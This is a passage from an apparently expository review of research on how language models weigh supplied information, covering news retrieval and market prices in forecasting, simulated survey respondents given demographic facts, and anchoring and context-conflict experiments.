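Some of this rise may be reasonable. For an event with a 15% chance, an article that treats both outcomes evenly makes the event sound more likely than it is, and a reader who trusts the article should raise their forecast. Much genuine news has the same effect, because journalists write about a ceasefire or merger when it might happen and seldom report that nothing is going on. A forecaster has to correct for this selective coverage, and these models didn't do so. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats anything on the topic as strong evidence, which fits the failure to judge the strength of evidence in the previous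 section.

The harm was smaller for a version of Qwen whose prompt stressed base rates and told it to discount speculative coverage. This version scored 0.184 instead of 0.250 and had the best AUC of the Qwen versions, 0.744. The improvement can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because this version also kept at most five articles instead of ten and required a higher relevance rating.

The other change was to make a separate forecast from each article, plus one with no article, and take the median. This lowered the Brier score to 0.222. If each article raises the forecast slightly, a model given seven together may add up the increases, whereas the median of separate forecasts reflects roughly one of them. The method works less well when the articles contain evidence that is informative only in combination.

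Even so, both versions did worse than the same model with no news (0.159), which itself did worse than answering 15% every time. Qwen2.5-7B is a small model from 2024, so a current system with better search might not do as badly.

### A test in which retrieval helped

In *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026), retrieval improved the Brier scores of eight of nine open models. The models had 3 to 32 billion parameters and were not much larger than Lu and Zhang's, so size alone doesn't explain the different result.

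The researchers built a fixed archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments and asked language models about 216 prediction markets that had already closed. For each market, software blocked anything posted after a cutoff date, which was at least a day before the market closed. The model wrote queries, read the results, noted what information was still missing and searched again, for up to three rounds. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, had the biggest proportional improvement, with its score falling from 0.234 to 0.179 (lower is better).

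The choice of questions favoured retrieval. The researchers kept only markets for which the archive held strong evidence, and they judged this partly by how well the posts supported the outcome that occurred. That makes sense for testing whether models can use good evidence, but a forecaster can't choose questions this way.

*Hindcast* also balanced the outcomes, so that 106 of its 216 markets resolved YES, whereas 83% of the original pool had resolved NO. This matters a great deal if reading about an event raises the probability a model gives it. An average forecast of 49% was 34 points too high on Lu and Zhang's questions, but it would be almost exactly right in a set where 49% of events happen. A balanced set can therefore hide the overestimation that caused most of the loss of accuracy in Lu and Zhang's study. The average forecasts in *Hindcast* would show how much of the disagreement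 between the two studies this explains, but the paper gives only accuracy and Brier scores.

Retrieval could also improve a model's Brier score while reducing the share of markets it got right. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 66% to 60% with retrieval, but its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because its wrong forecasts became less confident. Only a small version of DeepSeek R1 got a worse Brier score, which rose from 0.256 to 0.318. Ye and colleagues think its long reasoning left too little room for the evidence.

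Retrieval did the clearest harm on questions about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week. Most songs don't, and a model without retrieval stayed near that base rate and was usually right. With retrieval, it found fans' excitement about the coming release and counted it as evidence for YES. Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with engineers and lawyers made a similar error when they relied on a description of one person instead of what they knew about the group.

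### Which topics benefit

Karkar and Chopra's results by topic come from small samples, but *Hindcast* shows most of the same pattern with different models and sources. Its figures are the number of wrong forecasts that retrieval corrected minus the number of right forecasts that it made wrong, across eight models.

| Topic | Change in accuracy with news snippets (Karkar and Chopra) | Net calls corrected with Reddit posts (Ye and colleagues) |
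|---|---|---|
| Finance or trading | +12 points | +7 |
| Sports | +7 points | +16 |
| Politics | +1 point | −7 |
| Technology | −10 points | −5 |
| Entertainment | −14 points | −31 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the gains in sports and trading to people posting concrete facts that bear directly on the result, such as injuries or current prices. Discussion of entertainment and technology, they suggest, contains more hype and rumour. Their evidence also suggests that retrieval is less helpful in markets that stay open for a long time. In the markets open longest, it made 144 correct forecasts wrong and 106 wrong forecasts correct, perhaps because speculation had more time to accumulate.

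However, a question's topic does not reliably predict whether added text will help. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which used live questions and news from across the web, added sources seemed most useful in politics and less useful in entertainment and sports. The text's content probably matters more than its subject.

A forecaster may need to know when further searching will turn up nothing useful. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to forecast and search at the same time, rewarding it according to how events turned out. Its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, while its accuracy rose and its calibration error fell by 31%. The training may have improved the model's judgment in other ways, so this doesn't prove that searching less made it more accurate. The choice of search tool seems to matter little. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compared eleven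 bots that ran the same model with different search tools, and the differences in score could all have been due to chance.

### When the supplied information is a market price

Unlike a news article, a prediction-market price can be read as a probability, because traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price also already reflects most public news. On Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, market prices had a Brier score of 0.074, far better than any version of their forecaster.

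ForecastBench has included such prices in some prompts since it began. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo only matched the median forecast of ordinary people, even with news and crowd forecasts in the prompt.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of ForecastBench's public data, provides the best recent measurement. The benchmark's organisers run their own models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. Scores equal 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after adjusting for question difficulty. Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

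| Forecast | Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Models with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The supplied price, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |

Giving the models the price improved their forecasts in 29 of 30 rounds, and by a large amount. But they would have done even better by copying the price, since their own forecasts achieved only nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that copying would have produced.

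That is the opposite of overweighting, or at least it has the opposite remedy. As the formula for w* in the first section implies, a figure much more accurate than the forecaster's own estimate deserves nearly all the weight. The models may have moved too little towards the price, or their answers may have varied at random around a sensible value. The index can't distinguish between these explanations. The first explanation would fit the earlier finding in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that models stay well short of certainty when the market is nearly certain.

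Some models copy the price they are given. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the supplied prices. It gave the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. For a time this made it the best model on market questions, ahead of newer ones. GPT-4.5 weighted the price almost perfectly by the definition used here, but its score was hardly a measure of its own ability to forecast.

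This also complicates claims that AI systems match superforecasters. Dominus calculates that 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than someone who submitted the supplied price unchanged. Cassi's system scored about 5.7 points above that baseline, and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, scored about 4.7 points above it. So the best systems seem to improve on the price, but much of everyone's accuracy comes from the price itself.

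*LLM-as-a-Prophet* tested market prices and news on the same 100 events, which makes it the most useful source for comparing the two. On average, models did best with both and worst with neither. Prices alone were almost as good as both, though adding news made the results more consistent. In the paper's larger set of 1,367 events, several leading models that had both prices and news beat the market when the result was still far off. In the last few hours, the market was more accurate because traders reacted faster to events.

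Text that bears closely on the question can still add information beyond the market price. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) asked models to predict whether particular words would come up in companies' calls with investors. Relevant text substantially improved the forecasts, and combining a model's probability with the market's improved them further.

### Forecasting numbers with added text

Yes-or-no questions limit how wrong a forecast can be, since a probability can't go above 100%. Predictions of prices, sales or temperatures have no such limit, so a model that badly misreads one sentence can make a larger error.

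The Context is Key benchmark, released in 2024, tested whether language models can use text to improve forecasts. Each of its 71 tasks paired a series of past numbers with text needed to forecast the next ones correctly, such as a warning that a heat wave would increase electricity use. The best language models beat purely numerical methods, which can't use such text, overall. But language models occasionally produced forecasts so far off that the researchers capped the penalty for a single task to keep a few large errors from dominating the averages.

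Rare large errors of this kind can outweigh an improvement in most forecasts. If a text halves the error from 10 to 5 in 99 of 100 forecasts and causes an error of 1,000 in the other, the mean absolute error rises from 10 to about 15. A user who looked only at typical cases would conclude that the text helped, but the higher mean would be a reason to leave it out. It might be best to keep the text and reject any forecast implausibly far from the recent numbers.

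Newer models have done well on a realistic numerical task. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models estimate sixteen US economic indicators, including inflation, employment and home sales, before the government or industry bodies published them. The models searched the web and updated their estimates every hour for six months. The true figures didn't exist yet, so they couldn't be in the training data or the search results.

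GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with Bloomberg's consensus of professional economists on a score that gives more weight to indicators that usually move share prices. Accuracy varied widely from one indicator to another. The researchers checked whether the models had copied the economists' published estimates and found no evidence that they had. All four models could search, so the comparison shows that they can turn many reports and statistics into a good forecast, but not how much worse they would have done without that material.

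The researchers also left the models running for five days after each release, and the estimates quickly converged on the official figure. These models evidently give a published number close to full weight when it is the answer to the question, which is much easier than judging how much weight to give a rumour about a tariff.

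## Do models read too much into facts about a person?

Age, income and party are only clues to what a person thinks, whereas past inflation can be read directly from a published figure. Researchers and companies now give such clues to language models and ask how the person would answer a survey question or spend a tax rebate. These simulated respondents cost far less than real ones, so product teams use them to compare features and policy analysts use them to guess how the public will react.

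The practice is also a good way to test how much weight models give to facts about a person. Real surveys record both those facts and the person's answers, so researchers can estimate how much each fact should change a prediction.

In 2026 the Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of members of its U.S. survey panel. It gave a model each member's demographic profile and earlier answers, then asked for that person's answers to new questionnaires. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith's companion piece, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that they also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

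### How much politics explains

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) measured this exaggeration using ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. For each question, they described roughly 100 real respondents to two Claude models and two Llama models. The descriptions gave facts such as age, sex and education and, for the US survey, political views. In one version of the prompt, they asked for the person's answer, and in another, they asked for the probability of each possible answer.

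Their index is the share of the variation in answers that a fact explains among simulated respondents, minus the same share among real ones. To see how the share is calculated, suppose two equally large groups give average answers of 2 and 3. Each average is 0.5 from the overall mean of 2.5, so the variance between groups is 0.5², or 0.25. If the variance within each group is 0.75, group membership explains 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75), or 25%, of the variation.

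Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but they explained 60% to 69% among simulated ones. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among real Americans and explained as much as 67% among simulated ones.

These are the most extreme cases. The median excess across questions and groups was 3 to 10 percentage points on the US survey, depending on the model and prompt, and mostly 3 to 14 points on the World Values Survey. Still, nearly all the medians were in the direction of models reading too much into facts about a person, and most of the individual excesses were too large to be due to chance.

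### The missing noise

The share can rise because a model exaggerates the differences between groups, but also because it leaves out the differences among people in the same group. Real people with the same politics disagree about gender roles because of their upbringing, their mood, a misread question and much else. A model that knows only a few facts about them will tend to give them all the same answer. If it got every group's average right but removed 94% of the variation within groups, the share explained would rise from 10% to 65% without any overreaction to politics. (The standardised coefficients in the climate study had the same weakness.)

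Missing noise can't be the whole explanation when a model has to choose one option per person, though. If a group's real average lies between two options, a model can't match it by giving everyone in the group the same answer. Giving everyone their group's most common answer removes the variation within groups and also pushes their averages apart. For example, if 52% of one group and 48% of another agree with a statement, the simulated shares become 100% and 0%.

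Chen and colleagues found that simulated answers can exaggerate differences between groups. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but the simulated answers differed by 74. With single answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6's median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the US questions and 2.5 times on the others.

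Whether this counts as overweighting is debatable. The model was prompted to guess about one person, and the most likely answer is a sensible guess. The problem arises when a researcher adds up many such guesses and treats the total as a population.

Asking for probabilities lets a model answer 52% and 48% instead of picking one option, and it brought the estimates for whole populations much closer to the real ones. But on the US questions, the index rose slightly for both Claude models instead of falling, which suggests that they do overestimate how much these facts matter. The evidence would be stronger if the paper explained how it turned probabilities into a share of variation. If it used only each person's average predicted answer, the noise would still be missing.

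The exaggeration reduced accuracy only slightly on the US questions. Three of the four models had Brier scores of 0.52 or 0.53 for their probabilities (again on a scale from 0 to 2), against 0.50 for a simple table of how real people with similar demographics had answered. On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 0.80 and 0.89 and the table between 0.71 and 0.74. No model predicted individual answers better than the table on either survey.

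### How people respond to a pay rise

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on economic behaviour, with 32 tasks that use six US household surveys. Each prompt describes a household, its recent history and the state of the economy, and some prompts add a change such as a stimulus payment, a lost job or a hypothetical pay rise.

One task is to predict what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household said 5%. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30% to 40%.

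This fits overweighting, because the models expected households to react to the stated change much more than the households said they would. The models' overestimates were also largest on tasks that added a change. But Huang and colleagues didn't ask again without the change, so they can't say how much it affected the predictions. The models may instead have relied on textbook economics, which says that people should spend most of a permanent rise in income. If a minority of households would spend nearly all of the rise, the average answer is well above the median, so a model that predicts averages would look less accurate than it is.

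Overreacting was still more accurate than assuming no reaction. On the tasks with a stated change, Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had numerical errors 9% to 14% lower than those of a forecaster who always predicted no response. As the first section showed, a model can give a fact too much weight and still predict more accurately with it than without it, though some of the improvement here probably came from other facts in the prompt.

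The models appeared to make the opposite mistake on questions with only a few possible outcomes, where they predicted the most common outcome too often. In one task, half of the unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the three leading models predicted this for 94% to 100% of the workers. They missed every worker who left the labour force. In five of nine such tasks, GPT-6 Astra predicted the most common outcome for every case.

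Both mistakes may come from making one best guess per person. If staying unemployed is the most likely outcome for nearly every worker, a model making best guesses will predict it for nearly every worker, even though half of those guesses will be wrong. Best guesses hide differences between groups when the same outcome is most likely in every group, and exaggerate them when the most likely outcome varies between groups.

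### Giving the model someone else's record

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Yen and Ku, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of demographic facts by changing only those facts in the prompt. In the main tests, every prompt contained eight of a real American's earlier survey answers. Some prompts added that person's record of 15 facts, including age, income, race and religion. Others instead added the record of a randomly chosen stranger, a census record or an invented persona.

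The researchers gave these prompts to eleven open-weight models, using one survey on economic inequality and another on national identity. For comparison, they fitted a statistical model to real people's answers using the same information.

The person's own record barely improved predictions for individuals. It lowered the median model's Brier score by 3% on the inequality survey and 1% on the identity survey. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* also found that adding demographics to a person's earlier answers improves predictions only slightly.

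The record helped even less with estimates of the whole population. With earlier answers alone, the models' estimates were 22 to 51 points from the real results, and adding the records brought the median model less than 1 point closer. A stranger's record helped about as much as the person's own, so most of this small gain did not come from facts about the actual respondents.

The results were different for comparisons between groups. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the clear differences between real groups also appeared in the simulated answers. On the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 23% of these differences when given no record, 42% when given the person's own record and 12% when given a stranger's.

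A stranger's record made the predictions less accurate because the models' answers followed it. For example, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments outside retirement accounts than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. In the simulated answers, the difference was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the income stated in the prompt, but only 2 points when they grouped them by the respondents' actual incomes.

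The statistical model also followed false records, though to a lesser extent, and doing so isn't overweighting in itself. Giving the models ten facts about a stranger instead of no record raised the statistical model's Brier score by 0.004 and the median language model's by 0.020. When the researchers grouped answers by people's true characteristics, the statistical model still reproduced 27% of the differences between groups on the inequality survey, compared with 12% for the median language model. The language models therefore seem to have relied too much on demographic labels and too little on the eight answers.

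### Group differences that are too small

Even with the correct record, the models in this study usually understated the differences between groups. The median simulated difference was about a fifth of the real one on both surveys. The statistical model's differences were 74% of the real size on one survey and 55% on the other.

The models predicted people's circumstances much better than their attitudes. On the inequality survey, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances such as debts and savings, but only 22% of the differences in opinion. The statistical model reproduced 92% and 77% respectively, so the available information was enough to predict many of the differences in opinion. Income was among the most useful facts, as expected in a survey about money.

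Religion was among the characteristics the models handled worst. Roman Catholics in the survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government has no responsibility to provide an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so. On another question, the share who thought the government should not make it a priority to reduce economic inequality was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White ones, but seven models predicted that the two groups would be within 5 points of each other.

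These results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who found that models exaggerate group differences. One likely reason is that the studies supplied different facts. Chen and colleagues found the most extreme exaggerations for political views, which were not in the records Wang and colleagues used. Models may make much stronger assumptions about how conservatives and liberals differ than about how Catholics and atheists do.

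How researchers collect answers may also matter. Wang and colleagues calculated the probability of every option, and point out that drawing a single answer per person can make a common opinion look nearly unanimous. Their models' estimates for the whole population were also far off. If a model puts most of its probability on the same option for everyone, its estimates for different groups can't differ much.

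The two findings can also both be true. A fact can explain too much of the variation in simulated answers even when the differences between groups are too small, if the variation within groups has shrunk even more than those differences.

### What a person's earlier answers add

A person's earlier answers can be more informative than their demographic record. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, using a European survey of people aged 50 and over. They had Qwen 3 14B, a fairly small model, predict a withheld answer from either seven demographic facts about a person or those facts plus about 175 of the person's other answers.

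Across 15 questions and 5,461 people, the extra answers reduced the average distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers from 0.42 to 0.28, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The longer prompts did better on 12 questions, made almost no difference on life satisfaction, and did slightly worse on depression and on changes in memory.

Predictions for individuals improved too. When the model predicted people's chances of working full-time after age 63, the correlation with their own estimates rose from 0.08 to 0.28. A standard machine-learning method trained on the survey reached 0.44, so the model was still missing much of the predictive information in the answers.

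With demographics alone, the model's predictions tended towards the middle of the scale and rarely matched people with extreme views. The model also overestimated people's arithmetic. When asked how much €2,000 would grow to in two years at 10% interest, the simulated people almost always gave the correct answer, €2,420, while real people were right less often. Adding people's other answers made the simulated errors somewhat more realistic. In this case the model's own knowledge made its predictions less accurate, and supplying more information about the person helped.

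Some of the improvement may have come from near-duplicates of the target question, because Garzón and colleagues removed only that question and left closely related ones in the prompt. Wang and colleagues cite a less encouraging study by Peng and colleagues, in which digital twins built from hundreds of answers responded much like twins built from demographics alone. Gupta (2026) likewise reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins do not yet reproduce the views of the individuals they represent.

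Models can also give too little weight to a very informative earlier answer. In four *HouseholdBench* tasks, people stated probabilities for events such as losing their job, and in 27% of cases they repeated their previous answer exactly. The models predicted a different answer too often. None of them beat copying the previous answer, although some did better on the people who had changed their minds.

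### Predicting groups from real results

Group averages are easier to predict than individuals because many personal differences cancel out. Supplied information has also helped most with predicting these averages. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) expresses accuracy as a number of respondents. A prediction is worth 27 respondents if its mean squared error equals that of a random sample of 27 people from the group.

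They tested models on 246 questions from weekly US polls conducted after the models were trained. The table shows how well Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model, predicted the answers of twenty groups, such as younger voters or members of a party. The last column, calculated from the worths, gives the typical error on a question that splits a group 60 to 40.

| Prediction for a group | Worth in respondents | Typical error (points) |
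|---|---|---|
| The poll's overall result, unchanged | 15 | 12.6 |
| Model without the overall result | 27 | 9.4 |
| Overall result plus the gap the model predicted | 116 | 4.5 |
| Model with the overall result in the prompt | 163 | 3.8 |

The third row shows why the overall result is so useful. Suppose the model predicts that 50% of all Americans and 58% of young Americans support a policy, and the poll finds 40% support overall. Adding the predicted 8-point gap to the poll result gives 48% for young people. If the model overestimates support by about the same amount in both groups, the error cancels. The supplied figure then corrects the model's offset, unlike in the climate study, where a model had to correct a large offset in the supplied figure.

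The model did better still when it was given the overall result and made the adjustment itself, so it must have weighted that result fairly well. For broad groups such as men and women, the overall result alone is an excellent estimate, worth 179 respondents, while the best model without it was worth only 34. With the overall result in the prompt, Fable 5.2 was more accurate than the unchanged result for every type of group, including these. The other ten GPT and Claude models also improved, and all of them were more accurate than the unchanged result on average.

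Results from other questions in the same poll also helped. When predicting the whole population's answers, Fable 5.2 was as accurate as a survey of 31 respondents without these results, 38 with results from three questions, and 50 with results from half of the poll's questions. The gains were largest when the prompt included a question from the same set, such as a rating of another politician. Recent results from other pollsters made almost no difference.

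The most useful supplied fact was an earlier result for the same question, typically 12 days old. Used alone, the earlier result was as informative as the answers of 286 respondents. Fable 5.2 adjusted it by less than 1 point on average, which raised the equivalent number of respondents to 390. For the other models, any gain over the earlier result was too small to distinguish from chance.

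## Is this the same as anchoring, and what causes it?

An earlier result for the same poll question is strong evidence about the next one, so Fable 5.2 was right to stay close to it. But people's estimates also follow numbers that are irrelevant to the question. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on anchoring, a roulette wheel stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

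Psychologists measure anchoring by dividing the difference between the estimates by the difference between the anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

This is the same as the weight defined in the first section. The correct weight for the wheel's number is zero, so any effect it has on the estimate is an error. A relevant figure should get some weight, but any excess is an error.

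### How to tell them apart

You can't tell from a single answer which error a model has made. Suppose a model is asked to estimate the average Guinean's guess of what percentage of Guineans would pay for climate action. Its own estimate is 40%, but it answers 60% after reading that 83.6% would pay. The answer moved 20 of the 43.6 points toward that figure, so the model gave it a weight of 0.46. The model may have overestimated how well people's willingness to pay predicts their guesses, or the number may have pulled the answer up, as a random number from a wheel of fortune does in anchoring experiments.

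An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the number and changing what it means. If the prompt attributes 83.6 to a random number generator, any movement of the prediction towards 83.6 is anchoring. If the prediction moves further when the same number describes willingness, the extra movement measures how much weight the model gives the number as evidence.

The opposite test would change the number but keep the meaning. For example, the prompt could say that 16.4% of Guineans would not pay. A model that uses the meaning should answer 60% again, while one that drifts towards any number in the prompt should give a much lower answer.

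The original climate results fit both explanations. Willingness was higher than the average guess in all 125 countries, so too much trust in the figure and a blind pull towards it would both make answers too high.

### Anchoring tests on language models

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on two kinds of anchor. In 60 questions, the anchor was part of a comparison, as in the wheel experiment. For example, a model had to say whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then estimate the number. In another 40 questions, the anchor was in an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", followed by a question such as how much a pelican weighs. Most models answered each version 100 times.

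The researchers counted a comparison question as anchored if high and low anchors led to clearly different answers and the index was above 0.4. Questions with irrelevant numbers counted as anchored if the answer changed by more than 20% on average. The table shows the share of questions that met these criteria for six of the models.

| Model | Anchored by a comparison | Anchored by an irrelevant number |
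|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 33% | 5% |

The larger models mostly ignored the slot machine but still followed many of the comparisons. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the criterion for irrelevant numbers counts changes in either direction. It shows that the number changed the answer, but not that the answer moved towards the number. The researchers also picked questions that the models were unlikely to be able to answer, which probably made anchoring more common than it would be in ordinary use.

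*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found anchoring in newer models. Seven models, including GPT-5.1 and two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, read short stories about managers' decisions and chose an answer from a scale of 7 or 11 options. Adding an anchor moved the answers towards it by an average of 16% of the scale, and by between 11% and 20% for each model. Anchoring was the only one of six human biases that the models shared. For instance, they reacted to gains and losses in the opposite way to people. However, only five of the stories tested anchoring.

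### When the design decides the result

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, showed how much an anchoring result can depend on the experimenter's choices. She tested 2,430 versions of the experiment, covering every combination of nine models, three descriptions of the model's role, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for extreme answers.

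The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. In people, it is usually about 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could therefore pick a reasonable-looking set of versions and report strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. Vaccaro draws no conclusion about whether models really anchor.

The range somewhat exaggerates the problem, because each of the 2,430 results covers one model and one question. Most studies average over many questions, which would narrow the range. Even if the effect were perfectly stable, 2,430 noisy measurements would include some odd results.

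In another experiment, changing the number of answer options reversed the effect. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions and began each prompt with a slot-machine number, or with a string of Xs as a control. A high number moved the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct up by 20% of the range of options when there were nine options, but down by 42% when there were two. The researchers used nine options in their main tests because the results had become stable by that point.

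In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the wheel experiment on six small, old models. The number appeared in both the opening statement and the comparison. He calculated the probability that each model gave to every answer from 0% to 100% instead of collecting single answers. Higher anchors usually raised the average answer, but by very different amounts. He left the question about African countries out of his rankings because the models may have read about the famous experiment in training.

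Taken together, these results make it likely that many models anchor on some questions. They don't support a single figure for how strongly.

### Why confidence matters

A model's susceptibility to anchors seems to depend on its confidence. Owusu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman in which confident models could resist anchors even when their answers were wrong, while models with low confidence were susceptible even when their answers were accurate.

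If a supplied figure is relevant, it makes sense for a forecaster to give it more weight when their own estimate is less accurate. But the best weight on a slot-machine number is zero, however little the forecaster knows. The models seem to treat the number as weak evidence and use it when they have little other information. If so, anchoring may be an extreme form of overweighting rather than a separate fault.

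*Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) found that example answers had a similar effect. The researchers asked two Llama and two Qwen models for facts such as a person's birth year or a place's population. Before each question, they put several questions about other people or places with their answers. The models' answers tended to be higher when the example answers were higher, even after the researchers allowed for the true value. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in the smaller models.

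Takagi and colleagues call these examples irrelevant, but that may be too strong. If someone has never heard of a town, the populations of eight other towns from the same quiz are some guide to its population. A rational guesser would rely more on the examples when there are more of them, and when the guesser knows less about the town, as smaller models usually do. Both main results could therefore come partly from sensible guessing, a problem the slot-machine experiments don't have.

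### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

The related study *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about matters such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Each question came with a document containing the answer, but the researchers had often changed that answer to a wrong one. They multiplied many of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10.

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a right document when its own answer was wrong |
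|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Every model followed correct documents more often than wrong ones, so the models could partly distinguish the two. As a sensible reader would, they were less likely to accept a number far from their own answer, and they followed the document less often when they gave their own answer a higher probability. Each 10-point rise in that probability went with a drop of up to 4.5 percentage points in how often they followed the document.

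These rates don't establish overweighting, because the right amount of trust depends on how often documents are wrong. Medical reference pages rarely misstate a dose by a factor of two. A model that usually believes them will do well in practice and badly in a test where the experimenters have altered the pages.

Later work casts doubt on how much confidence protects a model. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) sorted questions by how certain models were of the answer. When the prompt contained a single contradicting source, four of five models followed it in 97% to 100% of cases when they were least certain and 94% to 99% when they were most certain. Rates this high left little room for confidence to make a difference. The altered numbers in *ClashEval* were often implausible, which may have made the models more likely to rely on what they had learned in training.

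Even irrelevant text can interfere with a model's recall. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2024 study in which Cheng and colleagues tested six models on questions they could already answer, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. When given an unrelated passage first, the models did not use the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases. This is distraction, because the passage contains no alternative answer for the models to move towards.

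### A pull towards numbers in the prompt

Overweighting has at least six plausible causes. Researchers have tested three of them on numerical answers: a general pull towards numbers, misjudged credibility and, to a limited extent, the effects of training. The evidence for the other three is indirect, so they are still largely conjecture.

If models drift towards any number in the prompt, a meaningless number should move their answers, and a relevant one should move them further than its meaning justifies. The slot-machine experiments confirm the first prediction, at least for smaller models. In Owusu and colleagues' main test, the combined effect of low and high numbers on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was about 34% of the range of options. Since the options ran roughly from the low anchor to the high one, this equals a weight of about 0.34, close to the figure for people in the wheel experiment. For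 the two Llama models, the weight was 0.08 or 0.09.

Owusu and colleagues also traced this effect inside the four models. A language model processes text through about 30 layers, each containing components that pass information to components in later layers. The researchers ran a prompt without a slot-machine number and left selected connections between components untouched, but replaced the rest of the model's internal activity with activity recorded when the number was present. If the model's preference between the correct option and the anchor stays as it was without the number, those connections must carry most of the effect.

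They repeated this with larger and larger sets of connections and averaged how much of the effect each set accounted for. The best method of choosing connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means that even the smallest set accounts for the whole effect, compared with 0.36 to 0.71 for choosing whole components. Connections selected using low anchors worked almost as well for high anchors, so each model seems to process low and high anchors in much the same way.

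The most important connections began in early layers in Llama, but in middle and later layers in Qwen. Huang and colleagues had also found that anchors acted in early layers, but they studied only ten questions and one Llama model.

This work shows which connections in the model carry the effect of an irrelevant number, but not why the number affects the answer. It also doesn't show whether a relevant figure acts through the same connections. Researchers could test this by replacing the slot-machine number with a poll result. If the same connections carried its effect, the case for a shared cause would be much stronger.

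### The same number can have very different weights

A general pull towards numbers can't explain everything, because a model's weight on a number can depend heavily on the words around it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They measured the weight on one source as

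weight = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (that source's figure − average of the other sources)

When this source disagreed with all the others and gave no reasons, its figure had little influence. Adding a plausible description of how the source had reached the figure greatly increased its influence, and adding statistics increased it further. The statistics had nearly the same effect even when they were impossible, such as a margin of error about 50 times too small for a survey of 2,400 customers.

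| Model | Weight with valid statistics | Weight with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Nobody knows the right weight for a lone source with a good method, so a weight of 0.7 might be reasonable. But impossible statistics should add nothing to a source's credibility, and here they added about three-quarters as much as valid ones.

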